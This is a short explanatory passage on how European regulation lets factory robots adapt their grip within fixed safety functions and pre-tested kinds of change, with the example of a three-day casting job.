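Regulation is less of an obstacle to adaptation in European factories. A manufacturer can keep the safety functions fixed, define the robot's task and movement space, and let the robot improve its grip within those limits. But before sale, the manufacturer must foresee and test every kind of change the robot may make without a new assessment. In a shop that makes one casting for three days, the robot could be allowed to learn the new grip on the first morning if the manufacturer had covered that kind of change. If not, the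 job could be over before anyone can approve it.
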